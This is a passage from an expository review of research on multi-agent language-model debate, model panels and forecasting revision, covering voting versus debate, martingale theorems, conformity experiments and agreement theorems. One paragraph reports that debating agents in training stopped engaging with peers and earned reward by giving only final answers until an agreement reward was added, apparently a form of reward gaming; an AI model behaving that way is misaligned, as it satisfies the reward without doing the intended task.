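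The experiment also included copies that revised their estimates without seeing their teammates' work. The comparison suggested that seeing other estimates made the copies converge, while the small gain in accuracy came from revision itself. This fits Bertalanič and Fortuna's finding that self-correction did at least as well as debate for most of the small models they tested.

### Panels with a mediator

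For their Delphi panels, Lorenz and Fritz gave five copies of a model different expert roles, such as malware analyst or compliance officer. The copies made estimates, then revised them after reading a mediator's summary.

Lorenz and Fritz tested their panels' accuracy by having them predict how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks, given other agents' success rates. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points across three benchmarks, which was far more accurate than guessing the other agents' mean success rate. But these predictions all came from the first round, before any feedback, so they don't measure whether revision helps.

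The panels did revise their estimates when Lorenz and Fritz repeated three studies of human experts. Two studies concerned how much AI would help cybercriminals, and the third how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. Nobody knows the right answers, so the results can show only how the estimates moved. In one of the cybercrime studies, different roles played by the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, and this fell to 0.5 after the mediator's feedback. The gap between the two models playing the same role hardly changed, falling from 4.8 to 4.4 points. Each panel became nearly unanimous while the models still disagreed, so agreement within a panel was a poor guide to how certain its answer was. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the spread of first-round estimates and the disagreement between models.

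Feedback can also lead a panelist to abandon a correct answer. One question in that study was about the size of ransom payments and was meant to cover only victims who pay. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and their average payment is $550,000. Four of the five Claude panelists multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000. The fifth interpreted the question correctly and estimated $575,000. After the mediator reported a mean of $254,000 and noted that one expert was much higher, the fifth panelist cut its estimate to $275,000 and gave as its reason that it was an outlier. On the GPT-5.1 panel, which had split the same way, the panelist with the correct interpretation kept its estimate and explained that the others had probably interpreted the question differently.

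When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all ten panelists' first estimates were within 6% of $550,000. Clarifying the question worked better than a second round of estimates.

### How human panels compare

The human experts in the same study also moved toward one another. Lorenz and Fritz's measure of spread within a panel fell from 0.73 to 0.55 between rounds for the experts, from 0.49 to 0.19 for Claude, and from 0.10 to 0.08 for GPT-5.1. The experts mentioned the panel's average or other feedback in 0.6% of their written explanations, compared with 46% for GPT-5.1 and 50% for Claude. These percentages include first-round explanations, written before there was any feedback, so the models must have mentioned it in nearly all of their second-round explanations. The average may have influenced the experts without their mentioning it.

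Research on whether discussion makes people more accurate has had mixed results. Schneider and Schramm cite experiments by Hanea and colleagues (2021) and Fraser and colleagues (2023) in which structured discussion improved experts' calibration even when everyone had the same background material. Li and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues in which seeing other people's estimates made a group's opinions less diverse without making the group more accurate. Experts who have read the same briefing still differ in their training and experience, so discussion among them may add more information than discussion among copies of a single model.

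### A debate written by one model

The simplest way to get opposing arguments is to have one model write both sides before it forecasts. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 37 variations on a plain request for a probability, including a "simulated debate" prompt. They tried each on 100 questions that resolved in December 2024, using four models that are now well out of date: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

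The simulated debate improved the Brier score by an estimated 0.003 over the plain request (p = 0.801 after adjusting for the number of prompts). A simpler analysis put the improvement at 0.008, which was also not significant. The uncertainty range for that second estimate runs from an improvement of about 0.023 to a worsening of 0.007, so the test could easily have missed a gain as large as the one Schneider and Schramm found. A related prompt, "simulated dialogue", made forecasts slightly worse, but not significantly.

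Only two of the 37 prompts had a clear effect in the main analysis, and both made forecasts less accurate. One, an instruction to use Bayesian reasoning, worsened the Brier score by 0.030 and produced the most extreme forecasts. These were on average 20 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain request and 14 for the simulated debate. More elaborate reasoning made the models more confident but gave them no new facts about the event.

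### Revising after new research

A forecasting agent can instead look for new facts itself. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a 35-billion-parameter model to search the web in stages. At the end of each stage, the agent writes notes, called a belief state, that record its current probability, its evidence and what it still needs to find out. It then discards the raw search results and continues from these notes. Chai and colleagues scored the probability in each belief state after the events had resolved.

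| Brier score, first → last belief state | PPO version | GRPO version |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench (229 questions) | 0.200 → 0.160 | 0.176 → 0.183 |
| FutureX (53 questions) | 0.153 → 0.133 | 0.121 → 0.116 |
| Polymarket (126 questions) | 0.177 → 0.147 | 0.187 → 0.153 |

The two versions were trained with different reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. Accuracy improved in five of the six comparisons. The exception was the GRPO version on ForecastBench, where the average confidence (the probability given to the likelier outcome) rose from 69.8% to 74.9% while the Brier score got slightly worse. Someone who saw only the probabilities might have assumed that the research was improving the forecasts. For the PPO version, accuracy changed little over the last quarter of the research on any of the three sets, so most of the benefit came earlier.

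The PPO version's gains of 0.020 to 0.040 are several times larger than the 0.009 that Schneider and Schramm's mixed groups gained or the 0.005 that InfoDelphi gained from its exchange. The comparison is rough because the models, questions and starting points differ. An agent's first belief state comes from unfinished research, while the copies in InfoDelphi had documents to read before their first forecast. Some of the agent's improvement therefore only brings it to where a better-informed forecaster would have started.

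Two of the agents' searches show how new information made a forecast more accurate. One question was whether Airbnb's stock would reach $188 in a certain week. The PPO version found a high of $189.33 and forecast 98%, then found that only prices after the market's creation counted. Its forecast fell to 58%, 47% and finally 45%, and the stock did not reach the target in time. The other question was whether a character would say "leprechaun" in a television episode. The GRPO version first forecast 4% because the word is rare, but it raised its forecast to 94% after reading that a central character was half leprechaun, and the word was spoken in the episode.

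In both cases, the agent had also looked up the prediction market's price, which combines the forecasts of many people. Part of the improvement may come from moving toward that price. Blocking access to market prices would show how much the agents learned from the other evidence.

The way an agent records its beliefs also affects its forecasts. Before any extra training of the model, Chai and colleagues' note-taking system improved the Brier score on the Polymarket questions from 0.221 to 0.193. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a similar system improved the forecasts of two of three models. For those two, the typical variation between repeated attempts at the same market question fell from about 0.10 to 0.03. The third model showed no overall gain, and its forecasts varied slightly more. A revision of a few percentage points is hard to distinguish from random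 variation if asking the same model again could change its forecast by 10.

An opposing argument could partly substitute for research if it directed the model to the fact its forecast depended on. Models are poor at identifying such facts in advance. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict which factual questions their own forecasts would disagree about, then compared the predictions with the actual disagreements. Across 15 Metaculus questions and 59 college basketball games, the predictions matched them less often than if the two lists had been shuffled at random.

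A model can fail to predict where its own forecasts will disagree. Before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, a model predicted that its forecasts would depend on free throws, but one point on which they differed was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Missing information does not explain the failure for the basketball games, because the model had read all the scouting reports on which the forecasts were based. Reading a single finished forecast helped somewhat, but the model still missed many of the disagreements. Reber and colleagues found them reliably only by generating many forecasts and comparing their reasoning in pairs. An opponent that sees just one forecast may therefore rebut a point that would not change the answer.

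## Why rebuttal may add nothing beyond a vote

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared debate with a vote on the models' first answers across seven benchmarks and found that debate did no better on average. To explain this, they proved that if identical agents revise their answers by counting one another's, debate does not change each agent's average chance of being correct.

### Five agents on seven benchmarks

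Choi and colleagues had five copies of a model answer each question independently and used a majority vote on those answers as the baseline. The copies then revised their answers for two, three or five rounds and voted again. In one arrangement each copy read all the others' responses, in another it read only some of them, and in a third a central agent combined everyone's responses. The benchmarks were arithmetic expressions, GSM8K, professional medicine and formal logic from MMLU, CommonSenseQA, HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a text) and HH-RLHF (choosing the more helpful or harmless of two samples).

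| Average accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.05 | 62.03 |
| Worst of nine debate settings | 65.51 | 56.70 |
| Best of nine debate settings | 73.77 | 69.90 |
| Vote without debate | 76.91 | 72.42 |

Both of the best settings stopped after two rounds. The vote needed only five answers per question, while five rounds of debate need thirty if everyone revises in every round.

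With Qwen, the vote's higher average came entirely from arithmetic, where it scored 99% against 76% for the best overall debate setting, and GSM8K, where it scored 94% against 89%. On the other five tasks, that debate setting averaged 70.3% and the vote 69.1%. With the best debate setting chosen separately for each task, debate beat the vote on all five, but by only two to eight questions on tests of 126 to 300 questions. Choosing the best of nine settings after seeing the results also biases this comparison in debate's favor.

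With Llama, debate beat the vote on only two tasks. On formal logic, it led by one question. On HH-RLHF, it scored up to 54.0% against the vote's 49.7%, but that task has two options, so both scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Whether debate or a vote scores higher can depend on how a program extracts the answers. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to end with the answer in a fixed format, the vote scored 94.0% on GSM8K and two rounds of debate scored 88.7%. When they used the extraction method from Du and colleagues' 2023 paper, debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0%. Some of the early gains from debate may therefore have come from revised answers being easier for a program to extract.

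Larger models gave similar results. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on GSM8K and the best debate 94.0%, and they tied on HellaSwag. With three GPT-4 agents on four tasks, the best debate setting and the vote stayed within a point of each other. Giving Qwen2.5-7B agents different roles, such as doctor or programmer, helped debate on the medical questions (84.2% against 82.4% for the vote), but the vote still led by almost 5 points on GSM8K.

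### The urn behind the theorem

The model in *Debate or Vote* works like an urn of colored balls, with one color for each possible answer. It has three premises.

An agent's answer is a random draw from its belief. If the belief puts a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, the agent gives the right answer with probability 3/5.

An agent revises by adding exactly 1 to an answer's weight each time it reads that answer, regardless of who gave it or what reasons came with it.

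Each agent's belief matches the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads. This is true of identical copies that all read one another, because they start with the same weights and add the same counts.

Suppose the agent with weights 3 and 2 reads one answer from a peer whose belief is also 0.6. With probability 0.6 the peer is right, and the agent's belief in the right answer rises to 4/6. With probability 0.4 the peer is wrong, and the belief falls to 3/6. The average is

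0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6.

The same happens with any weights. If an agent's belief in the right answer is p, its total weight is S and it reads n answers, then the expected number of right answers among them is np. Its expected new belief is (pS + np)/(S + n), which equals p. The belief is therefore a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value, given the past, equals its present value. Some debates end near certainty in the right answer and others near certainty in a wrong one, but the average belief in the right answer over many debates stays at 0.6.

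Choi and colleagues show that the third premise can fail when agents read only their neighbors. Take four agents in a ring, each starting with a weight of 1 on the right answer and 1 on a wrong one. If only the first agent answers correctly, the probability of answering correctly becomes 0.40 for that agent and its two neighbors, who read its answer, and 0.20 for the agent opposite. In the next round, the opposite agent's expected probability rises to 0.25 because its neighbors are more likely than it is to answer correctly, while theirs falls to 0.375. The expected average over all four agents stays at 0.35.

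Mixed groups behave similarly. If a model at 0.8 and a model at 0.4 have equal total weights and read each other, the weaker one improves and the stronger one gets worse, while their average stays at 0.6. Counting alone therefore cannot explain a gain for the whole group, such as the one Schneider and Schramm's mixed groups made in forecasting, but it fits their finding that groups of identical models did not improve.

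The theorem is about one agent's belief, but a debate usually ends in a vote, which can become less accurate even when the average belief does not change. Five independent agents who are each right 60% of the time reach a correct majority 68.3% of the time. If they have the weights above and all read one another's answers once, their shared belief becomes anything from 0.3 to 0.8, depending on how many of them were right. It still averages 0.6, but a new vote is right only 66.7% of the time, because debates that start badly lower the vote's accuracy more than debates that start well raise it. If the agents begin at 0.4 instead, the exchange raises the vote's accuracy from 31.7% to 33.3%. In this model, debate therefore moves the vote's accuracy slightly toward 50%.

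### Two meanings of "martingale"

Good forecasters also have beliefs that form a martingale, which makes the theorem easy to misread. Suppose a forecaster gives a claim a probability of 0.60 and is about to see a signal that is right 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a favorable signal would raise the probability to 0.78 and an unfavorable one would lower it to 0.39. The forecaster expects a favorable signal with probability 0.54, so the expected posterior is

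0.54 × 0.78 + 0.46 × 0.39 = 0.60.

A forecaster at 0.60 who expects to end up higher should already have raised the forecast. This is a standard for judging revisions, and the Martingale Score is based on it.

Now suppose the claim is in fact true. The signal is then favorable 70% of the time, and the expected posterior is

0.70 × 0.78 + 0.30 × 0.39 = 0.66.

If the claim is false, the expected posterior is 0.51. The forecaster therefore moves toward the truth on average whether the claim is true or false, even though its belief is a martingale under its own probabilities. Its expected Brier score improves from 0.240 to 0.203.

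Choi and colleagues' theorem concerns the average in the second calculation, where the right answer is fixed. If that average stays at 0.60, the agent has learned nothing about which answer is right, because a peer with the same belief and no other information only adds another draw from the same distribution.

An ideal forecaster who knew this would stay at 0.60. The urn agent moves to 0.67 or 0.50 anyway, which worsens its expected Brier score by about 0.007. Its update follows Bayes' rule for estimating how often agents like itself give each answer, but it treats this estimate as evidence about which answer is correct.

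### Do real debates behave like the urn?

Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of individual agents from round 1 to round 5 and described it as essentially flat. For Qwen2.5-7B this holds on most tasks, such as HellaSwag, where accuracy went from 79.0% to 78.7%. But on formal logic, accuracy fell in every round, from 49.4% to 40.5%.

The lines also seem to begin after the first exchange. A single Qwen agent got 81.4% of the arithmetic questions right, compared with 54.0% in round 1. On GSM8K, accuracy was 87.1% for a single agent and 77.4% in round 1. If the first exchange caused these drops, they conflict with the theorem, which predicts no average change in that round either. The limit of 512 tokens per reply may have contributed by cutting off longer answers.

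A more direct test supports the theorem better. Choi and colleagues took the agents' answers at a given point in a debate on formal logic and ran the next round five times from there. In six such tests, the round never changed average accuracy by much more than 2 points.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on whether models weigh answers by counting them. The researchers showed GPT-4o four peer answers and used the answer key to control how many were right.

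| Right answers among four peers | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

An agent that only counted answers would gain the same amount from each additional right one. GPT-4o gained 8 points from the first right answer, 47 from the second and 28 from the third, so it followed the majority more strongly than counting would imply. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) likewise found that majority pressure kept agents from correcting errors on their own.

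Following the majority breaks the martingale but still may not improve on a vote. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time and all adopt the majority's answer, individual accuracy rises from 60% to 68.3%, but the group's accuracy stays at the 68.3% that an initial vote would have given.

Hao and colleagues' main experiment shows this pattern. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and revised their answers once on about 1,040 questions where they disagreed. On those questions, individual accuracy rose from 36.9% to 42.2% when the copies reconsidered alone, and to 45.9% when they read one another's answers and reasoning. Over all the questions, a vote was right 76.2% of the time before revision and 77.35% after either kind of revision. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the others' reasoning turned 107 wrong majorities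 into right ones and 107 right majorities into wrong ones, and used 57% more tokens.

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, found that debate gave a small gain over the first vote. After three rounds among three copies of a model, the gain was 1.2 points for Qwen3.5-9B, 1.2 for Gemma-4-E4B and 0.5 for Llama-3.1-8B, though the Llama gain could be due to chance. When a group began split two to one and ended unanimous, it settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also reports a slight average advantage for debate among open-weight models, with many wins and losses canceling out.

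### What the arguments contribute

The urn model leaves out the content of the arguments, which is what a rebuttal is supposed to supply. Batra and colleagues measured how much that content matters by showing models only part of a peer's message. For Qwen3.5-9B, seeing only the peer's answer multiplied the odds that the model chose that answer over its own by about 1.8, while seeing the reasoning without the line stating the answer multiplied them by about 3.7.

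Models also give some sources more weight than others. When Batra and colleagues relabeled a peer's text as the model's own earlier response, the odds that the model would choose the answer in that text rose by a factor of 2 to 4, depending on the model. Describing the peer as having a strong track record instead of a poor one also increased its influence.

Arguments can change a model's answers without making them more accurate. In another experiment, Hao and colleagues gave models a wrong answer from one peer and varied what came with it. They chose questions on which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, so the rates at which models were misled are much higher than in an ordinary debate.

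| Wrong answer presented with | GPT-4o adopts it | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General text that solves nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Plausible but wrong reasoning | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

GPT-4o was more likely to accept a wrong answer even when the accompanying text was irrelevant to the problem. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was less likely to, which suggests it could recognize an empty argument. Plausible wrong reasoning misled all three models more than irrelevant text did.

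Whether debate can beat a vote therefore depends on whether right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* contrasts Choi and colleagues' theorem with one by Hu and colleagues (2025), which assumes that right answers can be more persuasive. In Hu and colleagues' model, at least one agent begins with a response that fits the truth better than it fits any error. Other agents who read that response become more likely to be right, and under some further conditions the debate beats a vote. The two theorems do not contradict each other, because Choi and colleagues' urn model assumes that right and wrong answers are equally persuasive.

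Hao and colleagues found that right answers had a modest advantage. They compared copies of GPT-4o that started wrong and had at least one correct peer with copies that started right, adjusting for how many peers supported each copy's first answer. When the copies saw only their peers' answers, 33.1% of those that started wrong switched to the right answer, and 24.4% of those that started right switched to a wrong one. When they also saw the reasoning, the rates were 40.4% and 32.1%. The gap was between 8 and 9 points both times, so reading the arguments made GPT-4o easier to persuade in both directions but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

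Even that advantage is limited, because 49% of the copies that started with a wrong answer and kept it when they reconsidered alone had no correct peer to learn from.

### Giving right answers more weight

To give right answers an advantage, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to lock an agent's answer as soon as it was correct, which reduces the corruption rate to zero. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy rose to as much as 83.6%, compared with 76.9% for the vote. Part of this gain would occur without debate, because an agent that can keep trying until it is right will improve by chance.

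They also tried two rules that need no answer key. Under one, an agent kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. Under the other, it adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both raised average accuracy for two rounds of debate from about 73% to 76%, still slightly below that of a vote with no debate.

#### Weighting answers by confidence

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, changed the counting rule so that each answer adds its stated confidence to the urn instead of 1. They proved that, under this rule, the expected belief in the right answer rises if agents tend to be more confident when they are right.

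In the earlier example, suppose the peer states a confidence of 0.9 when it is right and 0.5 when it is wrong. The agent's belief moves from 0.6 to 3.9/5.9 if the peer is right or 3/5.5 if it is wrong, for an expected value of 0.615. The expected value would stay at 0.6 if the peer were equally confident in both cases, and would fall below 0.6 if the peer were more confident when wrong.

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to state their confidence from 0 to 10 and to use other agents' confidence when revising. Before training, the models gave the right answer higher confidence than the wrong one in only 58% to 64% of pairs, where chance is 50%. Training raised this to about 76%. At one point in training, the agents stopped responding to one another and gave only a final answer. The researchers had to add a reward for phrases such as "I agree", so the agents could apparently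 earn the reward for being right more easily without paying attention to their peers.

#### Starting with more varied answers

Zhu and colleagues' other change affects only the start of the debate. They sampled ten answers instead of five, then selected five with as many distinct answers among them as possible. They proved that this helps if debates that begin with more distinct answers are at least as likely to end correctly. That condition is doubtful when agents count how many of them gave each answer, because replacing a duplicate of the right answer with a new wrong one reduces the right answer's share.

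The table averages their results over six benchmarks, with five agents and five rounds.

| Average accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 71.4 | 65.4 |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Vote without debate | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Debate from varied answers | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Debate with confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Both changes | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| Varied answers, trained to revise without confidence | 74.0 | 70.0 |

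Debate with confidence beat the vote by 1.2 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama, but the voting models had not received the extra training. Comparing the last two rows is fairer, since both involve trained models and varied answers. There, confidence added 2 points for Qwen and about 1 for Llama.

Starting the debate from varied answers added 0.7 and 1.0 points over the vote, but used twice as many first answers. Selecting five varied answers from the ten had a much larger effect on the share of questions with at least one right answer among the five, which rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. The debate therefore usually failed to pick out the additional right answers. A stronger test would compare this method with a vote on all ten answers.

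#### Training a model to judge competing solutions

*Learning from Self-Debate* extends the urn model with a term for an agent's private critique, its own judgment of what it has read. The average belief in the right answer rises if the critique puts a larger share of its weight on that answer than the agent's current belief does.

Suppose an agent at 3 to 2 reads one peer with the same belief, and the peer's critique adds one unit of weight, of which 0.8 goes to the right answer. The agent's expected belief rises from 0.600 to 4.4/7, or 0.629. If the critique keeps the same advantage over the agent's belief, the next two rounds add 0.022 and 0.018. The gains shrink because each round adds a smaller share of the accumulated weight. The agents' answers also become more alike, which makes the final vote less useful. These effects could explain why accuracy often peaks after a round or two.

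The training method is meant to improve the critique. The model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem, then reads one solution for each of its two most common answers and tries the problem again. It gets a reward whenever its final answer is correct, on the first attempt or the second. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of competition problems for five agents, before and after one round of debate.

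| Vote → debate (%) | Ordinary training | Self-debate training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8 → 33.6 | 34.1 → 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8 → 52.9 | 54.2 → 57.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2 → 53.6 | 56.7 → 61.6 |

For Qwen3-8B, debate went from 0.6 points worse than a vote to 4.9 points better. This is the largest gain over a vote among these remedies, and the comparison is fairer than most because the vote and the debate used the same trained model. But almost all of the gain came from three small problem sets. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, debate added only 0.2 points.

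The debate also used ten answers per problem, while the vote used only five. With 32 independent answers per problem (four on MATH500), a vote by the same trained model averaged 65.0%, higher than the debate's 61.6%. A vote on ten answers would show whether debate is more accurate for the same number of answers.

#### Debating only when the model is unsure

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* describes LASE, a system in which one model, the leader, first answers alone. If the probabilities of the words in its answer indicate high confidence, the process stops. Otherwise another agent challenges the answer and the leader revises it. If confidence is still low, the leader consults a supporting agent and, if necessary, an expert.

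The accompanying theorem gives a minimum gain over the leader's own accuracy. This minimum is the product of the share of questions on which the leader is unsure, the chance that a consulted agent has a right answer, and the improvement in accuracy when the leader reads one. If these were 30%, 50% and 20 points, the gain would be at least 3 points. The proof assumes that the leader benefits from right answers and, on average, loses nothing when the agents it consults are all wrong. Hao and colleagues' results show that neither assumption is guaranteed to hold.

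The measure of confidence did identify doubtful answers on MATH-500. Answers were right 85.5% of the time when their least certain word had a probability of at least 0.99, and 50.9% of the time when that probability was below 0.50.

| Gemini 2.0 Flash on MATH-500 | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 80.0% | 700 |
| Vote on seven answers | 86.4% | 5,200 |
| Three agents, two rounds of debate | 74.8% | 11,800 |
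| LASE | 87.2% | 1,100 |
| Vote on five runs of LASE | 88.0% | 5,400 |

LASE answered only 4 more questions correctly than the vote out of 500, so the evidence for its saving in tokens is stronger than the evidence for its gain in accuracy. Its lead was larger on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, at 65.2% against 62.7%, but that set has only 198 questions. With GPT-4.1-mini, LASE beat the vote by 0.4 points on MATH-500 and by 1.9 points on the hardest MATH problems, and the two tied on a set of school mathematics problems.

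None of the baselines let an unsure leader reconsider alone, so LASE's gain over a single answer may come partly from the second attempt.

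## When agreement means accuracy, and when it does not

The agents in Choi and colleagues' urn model can't learn from one another because none has information the others lack. Older mathematical work studies the opposite case, in which two forecasters have different private information and learn from each other's stated probabilities. Under strong assumptions, they always end up agreeing, but whether the probability they agree on is accurate depends on how their information combines.

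### Why ideal forecasters end up agreeing

In 1976, the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two ideal forecasters cannot "agree to disagree". He assumed that they share a common prior, meaning that they gave the same probability to every possible state of the world before either learned anything private, and that both revise by Bayes' rule. He also assumed that their current probabilities are common knowledge. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains this to mean that Bob knows Alice's probability, Alice knows that Bob knows it, and so on without end. The two probabilities must then be equal, even if Alice has no idea what Bob's evidence is. The intuition, according to *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022), is that two rational people can't both go on believing that they know more than the other.

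In 1982, the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed how two forecasters could reach agreement. The forecasters take turns announcing their current probabilities, and each infers what it can from the other's announcements. If the number of possible states is finite, their probabilities become equal after a finite number of turns.

In a standard example, Alice and Bob predict whether a number drawn at random from 1 to 9 is either 3 or 4. Alice learns only whether the number is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Bob learns only whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8 or equal to 9. Suppose the number is 1.

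| Speaker | Announced probability | Numbers newly ruled out for anyone listening |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 |
| Bob | 1/2 | 5, 6 |
| Alice | 1/3 | 4 |
| Bob | 1/3 | None |

Alice's second announcement is the same as her first, but Bob learns from it that the number isn't 4. If it were, she would have worked that out from his 1/2 and announced 1. An unchanged forecast therefore doesn't show that an exchange has finished.

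*The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) bounds the length of such conversations. Two forecasters need at most on the order of 1/(δε²) messages to be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, however much each knows. Two-bit messages are enough, so the forecasters needn't state exact probabilities. The bound holds because new information lowers a Bayesian's expected squared error by the average square of the revision. While the probability that the two are more than ε apart is still above δ, each announcement lowers the expected error by roughly δε². That error starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0, so there can be only about 1/(δε²) such announcements.

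Aaronson also concluded that each speaker should expect the other's next forecast to match their own on average, a condition that few real conversations meet. For example, Bob gives a 5% chance that someone will build useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice, having heard him, says 90%. She should then expect his next forecast to be 90% on average, not 10% or 15%. Her 90% already takes his 5% into account, and his next forecast will draw on her announcement as well as his own knowledge. If she expected his forecast to be lower on average, she should already have lowered hers.

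These results assume that both forecasters apply Bayes' rule and report honestly, and that each knows what the other could have learned. Bob could interpret Alice's 1/3 only because he knew how the numbers were grouped for her. The calculations can also be enormous. Aaronson gave a way for forecasters with limited computing power to imitate ideal ones, but its running time is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and that expression equals a billion when ε and δ are both 0.1.

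Critics have mostly objected to the assumption of a common prior. Aaronson replies that if two people's priors differ, something caused the difference, and before that they had the same prior. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) analyzes agents that begin with different priors and must first reach a common one by exchanging messages. In the worst case, this takes on the order of N²D messages for N agents and D possible states, so the length of the conversation does depend on the number of possible states.

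### Agreement without accuracy

Suppose two chambers of a parliament each adopt version A or version B of a bill, independently and with equal chances, and the bill becomes law only if the versions match. Alice knows which version the first chamber adopted, and Bob knows which the second adopted. Each gives the bill a 0.5 probability of becoming law, so they agree immediately and have no reason to revise their forecasts. Their Brier score is 0.25, even though their combined information determines the outcome. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, and Kong and Schoenebeck both use an abstract version of this example, with one random bit for each person.

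Forecasters who exchange arguments could move beyond their shared forecast of 0.5 if Alice mentioned which version the first chamber adopted. But that fact doesn't change her own forecast, so she may not think to give it as a reason. Rebuttals are also unlikely to bring it out, because the two forecasts already agree.

Real questions can have this structure. In Chai and colleagues' Airbnb question, the forecast depended on a recent high in the stock's price and on a rule that excluded that high. If one model had known about the high and another had known about the rule, the rule alone would have given the second model little reason to change its forecast.

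Frongillo and colleagues call such pieces of information complements, because each is worth more to someone who has the other. In the parliament example, learning the first chamber's choice lowers the expected squared error by 0.25 for someone who knows the second chamber's choice, and by nothing for someone who doesn't. Pieces of information are substitutes when each is worth less to someone who already has the other. Frongillo and colleagues' condition, called rectangle substitutes, requires this to hold at the start and after any partial disclosure.

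Kong and Schoenebeck define substitutes more simply, as pieces of information that are independent once the outcome is known. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 0.5, and Alice and Bob each read a different report that is right 70% of the time, with independent errors. If both reports favor the event, Alice says 0.70. Bob multiplies the odds, 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, and says 0.84. Alice infers that his report also favored the event and changes her answer to 0.84, which is the correct probability given both reports.

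Averaged over all the ways the reports could turn out, the exchange improves the Brier score from 0.210 to 0.181. Here that is better than averaging the two first forecasts, which scores 0.193. However, anyone who knew how the reports arose could multiply the odds from the two first forecasts and get 0.84 without any exchange. The calculation also requires two separate reports. If Alice and Bob had read the same one, the right answer would be 0.70, not 0.84.

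#### How close is close enough?

Frongillo and colleagues proved that near-agreement implies near-accuracy when the forecasters' information is substitutable. Accuracy here means closeness to the forecast that the pooled information would give, which can still be wrong about the event. If the average squared gap between the two forecasts is at most 4ε, each forecast's average squared distance from the pooled one is at most 10ε^(1/3). If the information is only approximately substitutable, the bound increases by the size of the violation.

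The bound is too loose to use on forecasts in whole percentages. If two forecasts always differ by one percentage point, the bound on the squared distance from the pooled forecast is 0.29, but that distance can never exceed 0.25 for an ideal forecaster. The two forecasts would have to agree to within about 0.00006 to guarantee a typical distance of 0.1. The theorem shows what kind of information makes agreement a good sign, but it gives no practical threshold.

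Kong and Schoenebeck's version has a tighter bound, measured in bits of information about the outcome. Suppose that, given everything said so far, no single agent's private information would add more than ε bits. If the information is substitutable, all n agents' private information together would add at most nε bits. With two agents and 0.01 bits each, complete pooling could improve the expected log loss by at most 0.014 nats, less than the 0.020 that Schneider and Schramm's mixed groups gained from one revision. An observer would still have to estimate how much each agent's private information would add, which the gap between their forecasts doesn't directly measure.

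Ideal forecasters can nearly agree for many turns and then disagree sharply when one announcement reveals new information. But Frongillo and colleagues showed that when forecasters have substitutable information, those who are close enough to agreement stay close.

### Calibration in place of perfect reasoning

Nobody can check whether a language model has the right prior, but we can compare its record of forecasts with outcomes. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces Bayesian reasoning with a condition on that record. In the paper's setting, a model and a person discuss a new case each day. They take turns stating predictions until they are within ε of each other, and then they learn the outcome.

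A party is conversation-calibrated if its predictions in each round match the observed frequencies even after the cases are grouped by the other side's previous prediction. For example, among all the cases in which the person said 0.50 and the model answered 0.70, the event should happen 70% of the time. A model that is well calibrated overall can fail this test. If it moves too far when the other side is confident and not far enough otherwise, the two errors may cancel in the overall figures.

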